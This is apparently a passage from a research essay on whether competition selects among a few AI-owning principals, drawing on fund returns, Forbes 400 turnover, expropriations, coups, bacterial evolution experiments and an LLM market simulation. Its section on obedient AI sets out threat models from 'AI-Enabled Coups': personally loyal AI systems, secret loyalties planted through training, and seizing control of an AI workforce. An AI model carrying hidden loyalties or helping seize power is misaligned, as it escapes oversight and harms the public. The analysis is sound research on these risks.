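Rich households can also invest in private companies and take on debt, so they resemble AI owners more than share funds do. In 2020 Andreas Fagereng, Luigi Guiso and colleagues published an analysis of twelve years of tax records covering Norway's whole population. People's average returns on net worth had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and the differences between people persisted. Annual returns were 18 percentage points higher for people at the 90th percentile of wealth than for people at the 10th. Fagereng and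 colleagues attribute the persistence partly to stable differences in how much risk people take and how large their assets are, and partly to financial knowledge and talent for business.

These numbers compare households across an entire country, so they are too large to use as a growth advantage among a few giant owners. But they do contradict the assumption in Fernholz and Fernholz's model that everyone is equally able to earn a return. Returns were also mildly correlated between parents and children, so children may inherit some of the advantage along with the money.

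A Swedish study from the same year, by Laurent Bach, Laurent Calvet and Paolo Sodini, gives risk a larger role. They used records of individual households' assets and debts, and found that expected returns are persistent and rise with wealth, mainly because richer households take more of the kind of risk that markets reward. Each household's own luck did not persist, but it still made long-term returns vary widely among the richest.

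Risk-taking could produce a lasting advantage without any skill. Suppose two investors buy the same index fund of shares, which returns 6 points a year more than safe assets, with a volatility of 18%. One holds only the fund, so she gains 6 points a year and loses 1.6 to volatility drag. The other keeps half his money in safe assets, so he gains 3 points and loses 0.4. The bolder investor's growth advantage is 1.8% a year and the relative volatility is 9%, so the crossover comes after about 25 years.

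Whether such an advantage counts as selection depends on its source. Willingness to take risks is part of a principal's strategy, so if it earns higher returns, risk-takers would systematically come to dominate, which is selection even if none of them is clever. A return that rises with size is different, because it goes to whoever is already large. Denrell, Fang and Zhao (2013), in *Inferring superior capabilities from sustained superior performance*, argue that anyone inferring a firm's ability from its record has to allow for such cumulative advantages. Inherited wealth also preserves the starting shares, unless heirs also learn to invest better.

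In 2018 Hendrik Bessembinder reported that the best-performing 4% of listed American companies accounted for the stock market's entire net gain over Treasury bills since 1926. Four out of seven stocks did worse than Treasury bills over their lifetimes. He attributed this pattern partly to compounding, which turns even symmetrical luck into a few huge gains and many modest losses. As an illustration, if identical companies had independent luck and a volatility of 50% a year, the luckiest 4% would hold about 84% of the group's total value after 30 years.

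Stated for two typical competitors instead of for a whole population, the estimates give these rough values:

| Comparison | Growth advantage δ | Relative volatility σ | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mutual funds, with assumed luck of 6% a year | 1.8% | 8.5% | 23 years |
| All shares against half shares | 1.8% | 9% | 25 years |
| Two firms with lasting profit differences and 30 points of other luck | 7.1% | 43% | 37 years |
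| Two firms in the first example | 2.8% | 28% | 100 years |

Only the spread in fund managers' alpha comes directly from data, and every row relies on at least one assumed volatility or return. The values are still less arbitrary than the slow and fast cases used so far. Based on them, a crossover of a few decades seems realistic for mature businesses, while 4 years and 225 years are both near the edge of the expected range.

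### When everyone is equally good

Luck can matter more as competitors become more skilled, if the differences in skill between them shrink. The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin calls this the paradox of skill. His best-known illustration comes from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who asked why no baseball player had batted .400 over a major-league season since Ted Williams in 1941. Gould answered that the general standard had risen and the gap between the best players and the average had shrunk.

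The table shows the variance decomposition with luck set at 20 points a year, for the original spread in skill and for a spread half as large.

| Years of results | Share explained by skill, spread of 2 points | Share explained by skill, spread of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 9% | 2% |
| 25 | 20% | 6% |
| 100 | 50% | 20% |
| 400 | 80% | 50% |

Halving the spread in skill quadruples the crossover time from 100 years to 400, even though luck is no stronger in absolute terms. The spread of ten-year averages falls slightly, from 6.6 points to 6.4.

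If every principal could ask an equally good superintelligent adviser how to build data centres, negotiate contracts or judge a research proposal, differences in competence would shrink. But principals could still grow at different rates, because intent-aligned advisers serve their principals' aims, and those may differ. One owner may want to reinvest everything, and another may want to spend half on a space programme. Each adviser would help its owner do so as efficiently as possible, and the first owner would still grow faster.

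How much more luck matters therefore depends on what caused the original spread in skill. In the example, the variance of skill is 4. If 3 of that came from competence and 1 from differences in aims, equally good advisers would leave a spread of 1 point and a crossover of 400 years. If only 1 came from competence and 3 from aims, they would leave a spread of 1.7 points and a crossover of 133 years. Studies of past firms can't show which case is closer to the truth, because Rumelt's method and its successors don't distinguish a greedy firm from a capable one as long as both stay profitable.

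Similar advisers could also make luck more alike, for instance if they all recommended the same chip design and it failed. If two owners have equal yearly volatility *v* and their luck has correlation *c*, their relative volatility is *v*√(2(1 − *c*)). Raising the correlation from zero to 0.75 halves this relative volatility. If advisers did that and also halved the spread in skill, the crossover time would not change. Mauboussin's claim holds only if differences in skill shrink proportionally more than differences in luck.

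Even if every adviser obeyed its owner, some could be better than others. An owner with more capacity could let its adviser think for longer, run more experiments and search through more plans. Differences in competence would then follow differences in capacity, and an early lead in capacity could turn into better judgement. The owners would end up nearly equal in skill only if good advice came to need so little computing power that adding more hardly improved it.

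### From thousands of firms to five

The spread in skill across thousands of firms gives only the odds that any particular pair differs by a given amount. In the first example, two firms drawn at random have a 28% chance of differing in skill by less than 1 point, in which case luck outweighs skill for at least 800 years. They have an 8% chance of differing by more than 5 points, in which case skill outweighs luck within 32 years. These cases average out across thousands of firms, but with five AI owners there would be only a few draws, and one exceptionally good strategy could change the outcome.

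The most skilled of five such firms would have the best average result after ten years a little under a third of the time, compared with a fifth by chance. A researcher with data on thousands of firms would easily detect the effect of skill, but someone who had to bet on one of the five would still usually lose.

Observing the five more closely wouldn't reveal how much owners of this kind differ in general. Vanneste notes that it is hard to estimate a source of variation precisely from only a few examples of it. Even if someone measured the skill of five owners perfectly and found a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard deviation in the population they came from could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 5.7 points. The five would therefore give little idea of how different the next entrant might be.

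Of the studies that Bowman and Helfat list, Thomas's 1988 comparison of 12 large British retailers over 20 years is the closest in numbers to a few long-lived principals. Differences between firms explained 83% of the variance in return on sales, far more than the roughly 5% expected by chance if luck were independent from year to year. Changes of chief executive explained less than a further 6%. But a grocer with thin margins can grow as fast as a furniture shop with much larger ones, because its goods sell within days. A lasting difference in return on sales may therefore reflect a firm's line of business more than its ability to outgrow other firms.

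AI owners' capacity at least tripled in 2025, whereas the businesses in the profit studies changed much less in size from year to year. In a market growing this quickly, one early decision about how many chips to order may matter more than a decade of slightly better management. Lasting differences between owners could also be larger, since only some can raise tens of billions of dollars. The evidence from mature firms and funds therefore fits a later period better, once growth has slowed and AI owners resemble established businesses.

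## What removes the largest holders of wealth?

The records of firms and funds show how quickly competitors gain on one another, but owners can also lose their position outright. Their heirs may divide the estate when they die, newer fortunes may overtake theirs, or a government or revolution may take their wealth. Frequent removals would limit how long an early lead in AI capacity can last. They would also be a form of selection if some strategies made removal more likely than others.

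### Turnover among the richest Americans

The best-studied group of very large owners is the Forbes 400, Forbes magazine's annual list of the richest people in the United States, published since 1982. Its wealth estimates are rough. Federal tax researchers found that when members died, the values reported for estate tax were on average only about half what Forbes had estimated. The lists are therefore more useful for showing who stays at the top than how much they own.

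*The enduring importance of family wealth* (Korom, Lutter and Beckert, 2017) follows everyone who appeared on the list up to 2013. *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (Arnott, Bernstein and Wu, 2015) counts how many of the original members and their families were still on it in 2014. Arnott, Bernstein and Wu work in investment and were arguing against the economist Thomas Piketty, who expects inherited fortunes to grow faster than the economy. The last column shows the yearly rate of exit that would produce each count if the rate were constant.

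| Group | Period | Exits | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members of the Forbes 400, including those who later returned | 1982–2013 | 1,523 in 12,792 person-years | 11.9% |
| Individuals on the first list | 1982–2014 | 366 of 400 | 7.4% |
| Families on the first list | 1982–2014 | 228 of 297 | 4.5% |
| Ten richest families of 1918, leaving the top 30 | 1918–1930 | 5 of 10 | 5.6% |
| Ten richest families of 1982, leaving the top ten | 1982–2014 | 4 of 10 | 1.6% |

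Some of the turnover among individuals is due to death, which firms and states don't face in the same way. The average member of the first list was already 62.

People can also leave the list without losing anything. The minimum fortune needed to get on it rose from $75 million in 1982 to about $1.5 billion in 2014, an eightfold rise after inflation, so someone whose fortune only kept up with prices would have dropped off. Dividing a fortune among relatives has a similar effect. According to Korom and colleagues, 30 people owed their places on the 1982 list to the Du Pont chemicals fortune, and by 1998 none of the family was left. The family might have stayed on the list longer if one person had held the whole fortune.

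The closest comparison for a handful of AI owners is probably the ten richest families of 1982, who left the top ten at a rate of only 1.6% a year. But that rate is based on four departures during an exceptional rise in share and bond prices. Share prices also rose sharply in the 1920s, yet half of the ten richest families of 1918 fell out of the top 30 within twelve years.

### Spending, luck and new fortunes

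Arnott and colleagues name ten ways in which fortunes erode, including taxes, fees, bad investments, gifts, lawsuits and division among children. If each takes 1% a year, a 5% annual return becomes a 5% annual loss, and the fortune halves every 14 years. The 1% is an assumption, but they also estimated that the fortunes of the families on the first list grew about sixfold by 2014. A passive portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds would have grown 28-fold with no taxes or spending.

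This is growth of 11% a year against 5.9%, or a growth advantage δ of about 4.7%. An AI owner that reinvested everything might have a similar advantage over one that spent and gave money away as rich families do. To compare that advantage with luck, we need the volatility of very large fortunes. *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality* (Gomez, working paper, 2016, revised until 2019) puts it at about 27% a year for members of the Forbes 400. The relative volatility of two such fortunes is then 38%, and the advantage would overtake luck after about 66 years.

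Gomez also found a correlation of only about 0.01 between a member's wealth growth in one year and in the next. If lasting differences between owners produced all of that correlation, they would account for 1% of the variance in yearly growth, and the crossover between two typical members would come after about a century. But a true correlation of 0.05 would shorten that to 19 years, and errors in Forbes's figures could hide part of a lasting difference. Advantages may also fade, since Zheng (2021) found that the wealth of newly rich households grows faster than that of older ones.

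Some family fortunes keep growing for decades. *Billionaire Bonanza 2018*, a campaigning report on inherited wealth, estimates that the Walton family's fortune rose from $1.8 billion in 1982 to $170 billion in 2018, in 2018 dollars. The fortune outlasted Sam Walton, who founded Walmart and died in 1992. This is a counterexample to Arnott and colleagues' argument that a fortune evaporates once its founder is gone.

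New fortunes displace old ones even when the old ones are growing. Gomez divides the growth in the richest Americans' share of national wealth, 3.9% a year from 1983, into three parts. The wealth of people already at the top grew faster than the economy, adding 1.9 percentage points. Newcomers richer than the people they replaced added 2.3 points, and deaths and population growth subtracted 0.3. The published version, *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares* (Gomez, 2023), attributes half of the recent rise in inequality at the top to newcomers displacing people already there.

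If luck in wealth growth follows a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale, the newcomers' contribution is

(ζ − 1)*v*²/2,

where *v* is the volatility of an individual fortune and ζ measures how evenly wealth is spread at the top. (It is the exponent called α in Bouchaud and Mézard's model.) With ζ at 1.5 and *v* at 27%, the formula gives 1.8 points, not far from the 2.3 observed. More volatility means that more people cross the threshold. As ζ falls towards 1, the richest pull further away from everyone else, so fewer people cross it, and those who do make less difference.

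Newcomers contributed 3.0 points a year between 1983 and 1993 but 1.4 between 2005 and 2016. About half of the decline came from lower volatility and half from the growing distance to the top. Fix (2023), in *The Great Gatsby Curve Among America's Über Rich*, also reports that mobility among the richest falls as inequality among them rises.

The size of the leader's advantage would matter for AI owners too. Suppose a challenger has a tenth of the leader's capacity and the same average logarithmic growth. At a relative volatility of 38%, the challenger has a 27% chance of overtaking the leader at some point within 30 years. If it starts with a hundredth of the leader's capacity, the chance is about 3%.

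Some of this turnover may be selection. Gomez found that newcomers' firms file about twice as many patents as the firms of people already on the list, even within the same industry and year. Displacement therefore seems to reward innovation, although a patent can result from luck.

Korom and colleagues found that heirs were 39% less likely to drop off the Forbes list in a given year than self-made members with fortunes of similar size and age. Heirs were more likely to slide down the ranking gradually, while self-made members more often either climbed or dropped off. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because Forbes can track a founder's shares more easily than an heir's scattered investments. But the gap is also consistent with the effects of volatility, which helps people reach the top but makes them more likely to fall below the threshold for staying on the list.

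### War, revolution and the return of elites

Walter Scheidel, a historian at Stanford, argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large falls in inequality have nearly always followed one of four disasters: mass-mobilisation war, transformative revolution, the collapse of a state, or plague. In Japan, for example, the richest 1% received 19.9% of reported income in 1938 and 6.4% in 1945.

Other economic historians dispute how regular the pattern is. Guido Alfani found that inequality in Italy fell after the Black Death but barely changed after the plagues of the 17th century, partly because rich families had by then adopted inheritance rules that kept their estates together. Daniel Waldenström attributes most of the decline in Western wealth inequality since the early 20th century to ordinary people acquiring homes and pensions, and less of it to wartime destruction.

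Both sides measure inequality, which can fall while the same people stay at the top. Suppose five owners hold 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10% of AI capacity, and a wartime levy changes this to 30%, 25%, 15%, 15% and 15%. The effective number of principals rises from 3.1 to 4.5, but the owners' ranking is unchanged. If a general instead seizes the largest owner's original 50%, the effective number stays at 3.1 even though half of all capacity has a new owner.

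In Japan, the Second World War brought both kinds of change. The American occupation dissolved the holding companies through which the Mitsui, Iwasaki and other families controlled their conglomerates, and the families never regained control. Many of the companies later regrouped under their old names, run by professional managers. Beckert (2022) describes corporations as legal instruments that owners use to enlarge and perpetuate their fortunes, but here many of the corporations outlasted the families' control. Whether a principal was removed therefore depends on whether the family or the firm counts as the principal.

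Families can recover from enormous losses. *Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina et al., 2020) studies the descendants of China's pre-revolutionary elite. The Communists confiscated the elite's land and kept their children out of good schools, and the generation that grew up under Mao had little or no economic advantage left. But the elite's grandchildren earn 16% more than people whose grandparents were not in the elite, and have about 11% more schooling. The paper found signs that families had passed on skills and values and that networks of relatives had survived.

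After the American Civil War, emancipation wiped out the wealth that slaveholders had claimed in other human beings. Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson (2021) compared white Southern households that had been equally rich in 1860 but had held different amounts of their wealth in slaves. The larger slaveholders were much poorer than the others by 1870, but their sons had almost caught up by 1900 and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940. Marriage and connections to other elite families seem to have helped more than inherited skills.

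These recoveries are limited evidence that former owners can regain control. A landlord's grandson who earns 16% more than his neighbours has not regained ownership of the village. Families also recovered through their professions and social connections. If AI systems did most skilled work, a magnate who lost all his AI capacity would have little use for his education, and his friends could help him only by giving him some of their own capacity.

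### When states break magnates

Governments also remove individual owners in peacetime. In October 2003 Russian police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man, who had financed opposition parties. He spent ten years in prison, and state-owned Rosneft acquired the main production unit of his oil company, Yukos.

In November 2017 the Saudi authorities detained princes, ministers and businessmen in a Riyadh hotel, accusing them of corruption. The attorney general later valued the settlements at more than $100 billion, a figure that outsiders couldn't verify. Many of the detainees, including Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, the best-known investor among them, kept part of their fortunes.

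China's government treated Jack Ma more gently. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market listing of his payments company, Ant Group, days after he criticised them in a speech. In 2023 Ant announced that his voting power would fall from more than half to about 6%. He stayed very rich but lost control of the company, the loss that would matter for a principal.

An owner can also keep a fortune after the state breaks up the firm. When the US Supreme Court split Standard Oil in 1911, John D. Rockefeller received shares in all the successor companies, which together were soon worth more than the original. According to Arnott and colleagues, he was the richest man in the world in 1918, with a fortune equal to about 2% of American output.

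### What a 1% yearly risk would do

No one has measured the risk of removal for owners of AI capacity, but rulers offer a rough comparison. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. There were about 150 countries on average over that period, so the average country had about a 2.5% chance of a successful coup each year. The risk was much lower in rich democracies.

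Suppose each of five principals has a 1% chance of removal each year, independently of the others. Each then has a 0.99³⁰, or 74%, chance of remaining after 30 years, so the group loses an average of 5 × 0.26, or 1.3, members. All five remain in 22% of cases, one is gone in 39%, two in 27%, and three or more in 11%.

The same average loss can come with very different odds of losing everyone, depending on whether the principals share the danger. If the only threat were a war that removed all five at once, again with a 1% chance each year, the expected loss would still be 1.3 principals, but there would be a 74% chance of losing nobody and a 26% chance of losing all five.

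Removals select between strategies if some strategies carry a higher risk of removal than others. Suppose a bold owner has a 2% risk of removal each year and a discreet owner has a 1% risk. After 30 years, both remain in 40% of cases, only the bold owner has been removed in 34%, only the discreet owner in 14%, and both in 12%. Even with this large a difference in risk, the discreet owner is sometimes the only one removed because there are so few removals.

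### Bad luck, bad traits and the wrong traits

In *Extinction: Bad Genes or Bad Luck?* (1991), the palaeontologist David Raup distinguished three ways species die out. They may die out at random, which he called a "field of bullets", or because they are worse adapted to ordinary life than their competitors, which he called a "fair game". The third, "wanton extinction", is selective, but it depends on traits that had little to do with success in ordinary times. A common example is the diatoms, algae that survived the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous relatively well. Many could form resting spores, which had evolved for seasonal hardship and happened to help when an asteroid impact darkened the sky. Raup thought wanton extinction mattered most in the history of life.

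In the peacetime cases, removal looks selective. Khodorkovsky and Ma had challenged the authorities in public, while Russian tycoons who stayed out of politics generally kept their companies. Visibility itself may be dangerous. Oliver Rui, a finance professor in Shanghai, and his colleagues found that after entrepreneurs appeared on the Hurun list, China's counterpart to the Forbes 400, their companies lost market value and the authorities were more likely to investigate them. People on a rich list differ from those who aren't, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment, but it suggests that governments don't choose their targets at random.

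However, closeness to the state doesn't reliably protect the wealthy. The people detained in Riyadh included Prince Miteb bin Abdullah, who had commanded the National Guard until that day and whom observers saw as a potential rival to the crown prince. After a revolution, closeness to the old regime can be fatal. In 1794 the French revolutionary government executed the chemist Antoine Lavoisier and more than two dozen others who had collected taxes for the king under contract.

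A trait that protects an owner under one regime can therefore endanger the same owner under the next. Suppose an independent owner faces a 2% yearly risk of expropriation, and staying close to the government lowers it to 0.5%. Suppose also that the regime has a 2% chance of changing each year, and that each change removes three quarters of the owners who were close to the old government. This adds 1.5 percentage points to the yearly risk of staying close, which exactly cancels the benefit. But 55% of 30-year periods contain no regime change, and in those periods 86% of the owners close to the government survive, compared with 55% of the independent ones. Anyone who observed only such a period would conclude that staying close was the better strategy.

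These cases resemble Raup's wanton extinction more than his fair game. None of the owners fell because they were worse at running a business, and Khodorkovsky and Ma had been among the best. Political upheaval could therefore remove the principals that growth had favoured and leave those that were obscure, obedient or well connected. We can't tell from a few dramatic cases how common this is, because we hear less about owners who were too small or too careful to attract attention.

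### How obedient AI could change the risk

Removing a powerful person has usually required many people to cooperate or at least stand aside. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) argues that soldiers in a coup tend to join whichever side they expect to win, so plotters try to make their victory look inevitable. Troops can also refuse orders, as in August 1991, when the Soviet coup collapsed after elite units declined to storm the Russian parliament building.

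Obedient AI security forces would not switch sides if their principal seemed likely to lose, and they would fire on a crowd if their principal wanted them to. A state or magnate with such forces would be much harder to overthrow, whether by a popular uprising or by its own generals. AI advisers could also warn an owner of conspiracies early and help avoid a public quarrel like the one that ruined Khodorkovsky.

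The same obedience could make seizure easier. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that the need for human support has long restrained people trying to seize power, and that replacing people with AI removes that need. They describe three dangers. In the military or government, leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone with access to the training process could give systems secret loyalties, which later systems might inherit as AI helps to build them. And a small group inside a company or government could gain exclusive access to capabilities such as planning, weapons development and cyberattacks.

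Stolen AI capacity would also be easier to use than a stolen oil company. Rosneft still needed engineers who were willing to work for it, but someone who gained control of the AI systems' instructions would acquire the whole workforce at once. If those systems also guarded the data centres, the owner would lose its defences too.

A coup inside a principal might not appear in the figures on each principal's share of capacity. If one executive secretly gained the loyalty of a developer's AI systems, the developer's share would stay the same even though a different person controlled it.

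Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers audit AI systems for secret loyalties, train them to refuse to help with coups, and give several institutions access to powerful capabilities. Training systems to refuse would relax the assumption of perfect obedience, because a system that won't help its principal seize power illegally puts the law above the principal's wishes. Owners who wanted such help would have a reason to avoid these safeguards, and if they took capacity from others, a larger share of it would be held by owners willing to seize it.

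Depending on which effect is stronger, the yearly risk could end up far from 1% in either direction:

| Yearly risk of removal | Average number of the original five lost in 30 years | Chance that all five remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15 | 86% |
| 1% | 1.3 | 22% |
| 5% | 3.9 | practically 0 |

The risk of removal could also change over time. Early on, owners might depend on systems that nobody had audited properly, and rivals might see a brief chance to act. Later, well-tested AI guards could make removal very rare. If the yearly risk were 5% for ten years and 0.1% for the following twenty, the five-member group would lose, on average, about two members in the first decade and 0.06 in the next two decades.

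## Would competitors converge on one strategy?

A strategy that brings faster growth and a lower risk of removal favours a principal only while its rivals use different strategies. If every principal adopted the same strategy, the growth advantage δ would be zero for every pair, and their outcomes could differ only because of luck and starting positions. Biologists have long argued over whether evolution leads separate populations to the same result.

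In 1989 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked what would happen if we could replay the history of life. He thought each replay would turn out differently, because early accidents change what can happen later. Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. He thinks life can take many routes but its "destinations are limited", as National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* puts it. According to *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, he reasons that life on Earth has a finite set of niches, each with only so many engineering solutions. One of his examples in *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* is the rotating motor that some microbes swim with, which evolved independently in bacteria and archaea, two very different groups.

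### Adaptation, chance and history in bacteria

Researchers can replay evolution on a small scale with bacteria, which reproduce within hours and survive freezing. In 1995 Michael Travisano, Judith Mongold, Albert Bennett and Richard Lenski used them to measure how much adaptation, chance and history each contribute to the outcome. *The roles of history, chance, and natural selection* explains how to tell the three apart. Researchers let many copies of one ancestor evolve in identical flasks. The cause is adaptation if a trait's average changes and the copies stay alike, and chance if the average stays the same but the copies spread apart. To measure history, researchers start with several different ancestors and check whether the descendants still differ by ancestry.

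Travisano and his colleagues took bacteria from 12 populations that had evolved separately on glucose for 2,000 generations. They founded three new populations from each on a different sugar, maltose, and let them evolve for another 1,000 generations. The 12 ancestors had differed in how well they grew on maltose, but their descendants ended up with similar fitness. Cell size, which had little to do with fitness, depended much more on history and chance. If AI owners followed the same pattern, they would converge on how to grow but continue to differ in whatever doesn't affect growth, which might include their final aims.

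The 12 glucose populations belong to the long-term evolution experiment, which Lenski began in 1988 and which is still running. Its website, The LTEE, describes their gains in fitness as very similar though not identical. The best-known exception involves citrate, which had always been in the flasks but which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues report in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018) that cells in one population evolved the ability to use it after 15 years, and that their descendants came to dominate that population. None of the other 11 populations had evolved this ability after 30 years.

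Zachary Blount, Lenski and a colleague then replayed the exceptional population from frozen samples. Citrate use evolved again in some replays that started from later samples, but in none that started from the earliest ones. The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008) quotes their explanation that an earlier change had made the crucial mutation more likely without raising the overall mutation rate. So the other populations lacked both the rare mutation and the history that made it more likely.

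Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, reviewed experiments of this kind and evidence from nature. They found that closely related lineages often evolve in the same way, and that lineages are more likely to evolve differently the more their histories differ. Losos said in WashU's *Replaying the tape of life* that there is little point in listing more cases for and against convergence, and that researchers should ask why it occurs in some cases and not in others.

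By that standard, the five American AI developers are good candidates for convergence. They hire one another's researchers, buy similar chips and borrow from the same published work. A developer and a defence ministry share much less history. But the comparison with the experiment is limited. Lenski's populations never shrink below several million cells, so chance rarely eliminates a mutation once it has become common, whereas a good strategy with a single owner can disappear with that owner. Firms also routinely copy one another's discoveries, which Lenski's populations cannot do because their flasks are sealed off from one another.

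### Do firms copy one another?

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three causes of isomorphism, the process by which organisations in the same field become alike. Governments and powerful customers impose the same requirements on everyone. Managers who are unsure what works imitate organisations that seem successful. Professionals with the same training bring the same habits wherever they work. The shared practice need not be efficient, since an organisation may copy others mainly to look respectable. AI owners could therefore converge on a strategy that doesn't make any of them grow especially fast.

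Chance may determine which strategy competitors converge on. In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur analysed technologies that become more attractive as more people adopt them. Suppose firms choose between technologies X and Y one after another, and each is equally likely to prefer either. A firm picks its favourite unless the other technology leads by at least three adopters. On average, one technology gains that lead after nine choices, and every later firm adopts it. X and Y are equally likely to win. Even if 60% of firms prefer X, Y wins 23% of the time.

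Under Arthur's mechanism, Gould and Conway Morris could both be right. Rivals in the same market may all converge on one strategy, as Conway Morris would expect, while a replay of that market may converge on a different one, as Gould would expect. Whichever strategy the rivals converge on, their growth advantages over one another disappear.

Robert Gibbons and Rebecca Henderson, by contrast, asked in 2012 why similar firms perform so differently for so long. Within narrowly defined American industries, a highly productive factory makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as an unproductive one. They considered four explanations: managers may not know they are behind, may not know what to do about it, may lack the incentive to do it, or may try and fail. They concentrated on the last, because many good practices depend on trust. At Toyota, for example, workers can pull a cord to stop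 the assembly line when something goes wrong, but they have to believe that the boss won't punish them for it. That trust may take years to build, so a rival that installs the same cord may not get the same results for a long time.

Obedient AI would remove much of this obstacle. AI workers wouldn't need reassurance from management, and copied instructions would work the same way for their new owner. Good advisers could also supply the missing knowledge. The main remaining obstacle would then be the differences in motivation described earlier.

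How much a strategy matters in the long run depends on how soon rivals copy it. In the fast case from earlier, the better strategy has an advantage of 20% a year and the relative volatility is 40%. The table shows the owner's chance of being ahead if nobody ever copies the strategy and if the owner's rival copies it after three years.

| Years since an equal start | Never copied | Copied after 3 years |
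|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 81% |
| 10 | 94% | 68% |
| 30 | practically 100% | 61% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 56% |

After three years of advantage, the innovator typically has 1.8 times its rival's capacity. Copying doesn't erase that lead, but once the rival has copied its strategy, the lead is the innovator's only protection against bad luck.

### Language models in a simulated market

An experiment from October 2026 shows that competition can quickly make participants alike. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 AI agents that solved arithmetic problems for money. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. One market fined agents 500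 for a wrong answer, while the other ignored mistakes but charged 1 unit for each token, or small piece of text, that an agent wrote.

Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace each one, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had the language model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't plan for the market. Any adaptation had to come from bankruptcies and copying.

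Rewriting alone could also change behaviour, because a language model may tend to make prompts longer or more careful. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore added a neutral condition without money, in which they removed two random agents per round and copied random survivors. They ran each condition ten times, with 25 rounds per run.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per task, first to last round | Founding agents with surviving descendants | Largest founder's share of final agents |
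|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

In both markets, no run moved against the average trend in either accuracy or token use. Every run with fines ended with higher accuracy and higher token use than every run with a token charge. The neutral runs were less consistent, and neither of their average changes was statistically significant. Still, their accuracy rose by 29 percentage points without any selection, about half as much as in the market with fines, so selection may explain only part of the rise under fines. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute all four changes in the two markets to selection except the increase in token use under fines.

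The payment rules help explain why the token charge eliminated so many founders. In both markets, a typical agent at first lost a little over 200 units per round, so it faced bankruptcy after about five rounds. By the end, an agent with 94% accuracy earned an average of 70 units per round under fines, but one that used 160 tokens still lost 60 under the token charge. The token market therefore continued to remove about two agents per round on average, compared with 0.74 in the market with fines. In eight of the token market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from one founder.

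Accuracy also collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, although that market never penalised correct answers. Models tend to make more mistakes when they write out less of their working. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all agents, so selection for short answers also selected against correct ones. Competition among AI owners could likewise eliminate an aim that nobody opposes, if the owners who hold it tend to grow more slowly.

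This convergence happened through replacement. If each founder's prompt had also included an instruction with no effect on income, such as praising a particular city, most runs of the token market would probably have ended with all the agents praising the same city. AI owners, by contrast, could copy a rival's methods while staying in business and keeping their own aims. The experiment is also far from a contest among owners because it used one model, one kind of task and agents that couldn't learn or negotiate.

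### The same growth policy for different aims

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2013 that competition among far-sighted planners need not favour selfish aims. In his account, animals rarely plan far ahead, so evolution gave them drives that lead them to survive and reproduce. But a planner who wants to fill the future with happy people has as much reason to acquire and defend resources as one who wants to fill it with copies of himself. Christiano argued that selection does favour patience, because people who care about the distant future will save and invest for it. Hendrycks, by contrast, later argued that evolution generally favours selfishness.

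Christiano extended the idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from an argument about board games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, so the second player can't have one. Christiano's assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an equivalent one that would gain them about as much "flexible influence", meaning power they can later use for whatever they decide they want. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals, suggested that it was better understood as a goal to work towards. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise to use in arguments.

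The same reasoning suggests that a principal with intent-aligned AI can instruct its systems to do whatever its fastest-growing rival of similar size does. Suppose five equally large principals all follow the best growth policy, and their luck is independent. Three want to spread human life through space and two want monuments to themselves. Each is equally likely to come out on top, so there is a 60% chance that the winner wants to spread human life and a 40% chance that it wants monuments. Selection then determines how principals grow but not which aims prevail. The aims behave like Kimura's neutral variants, whose chances of prevailing depend on how common they are at the start.

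Chance alone could also take centuries to produce a winner. In the earlier 99-to-1 contest with a relative volatility of 30%, it took about 235 years on average. If a shared policy made the two principals' luck more alike and halved the relative volatility, the average would rise to about 940 years. For most of that time, the distribution of aims would largely reflect the starting shares.

### What it costs to act on an aim

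Capacity that an owner uses for its aims today can't be used for growth. Christiano's answer, as Wei Dai quotes it, is to consider only an owner's preferences about the long term. Owners who care less about the long term then start with less influence over it, but this is a one-time disadvantage. If an owner sets aside half of its capacity for present enjoyment and lets the rest grow at the full rate, the growing half starts ln 2, or 0.69, behind on the logarithmic scale and falls no further behind on average. An owner who instead spends 2% of its capacity every year loses the same amount in 35 years and keeps falling behind.

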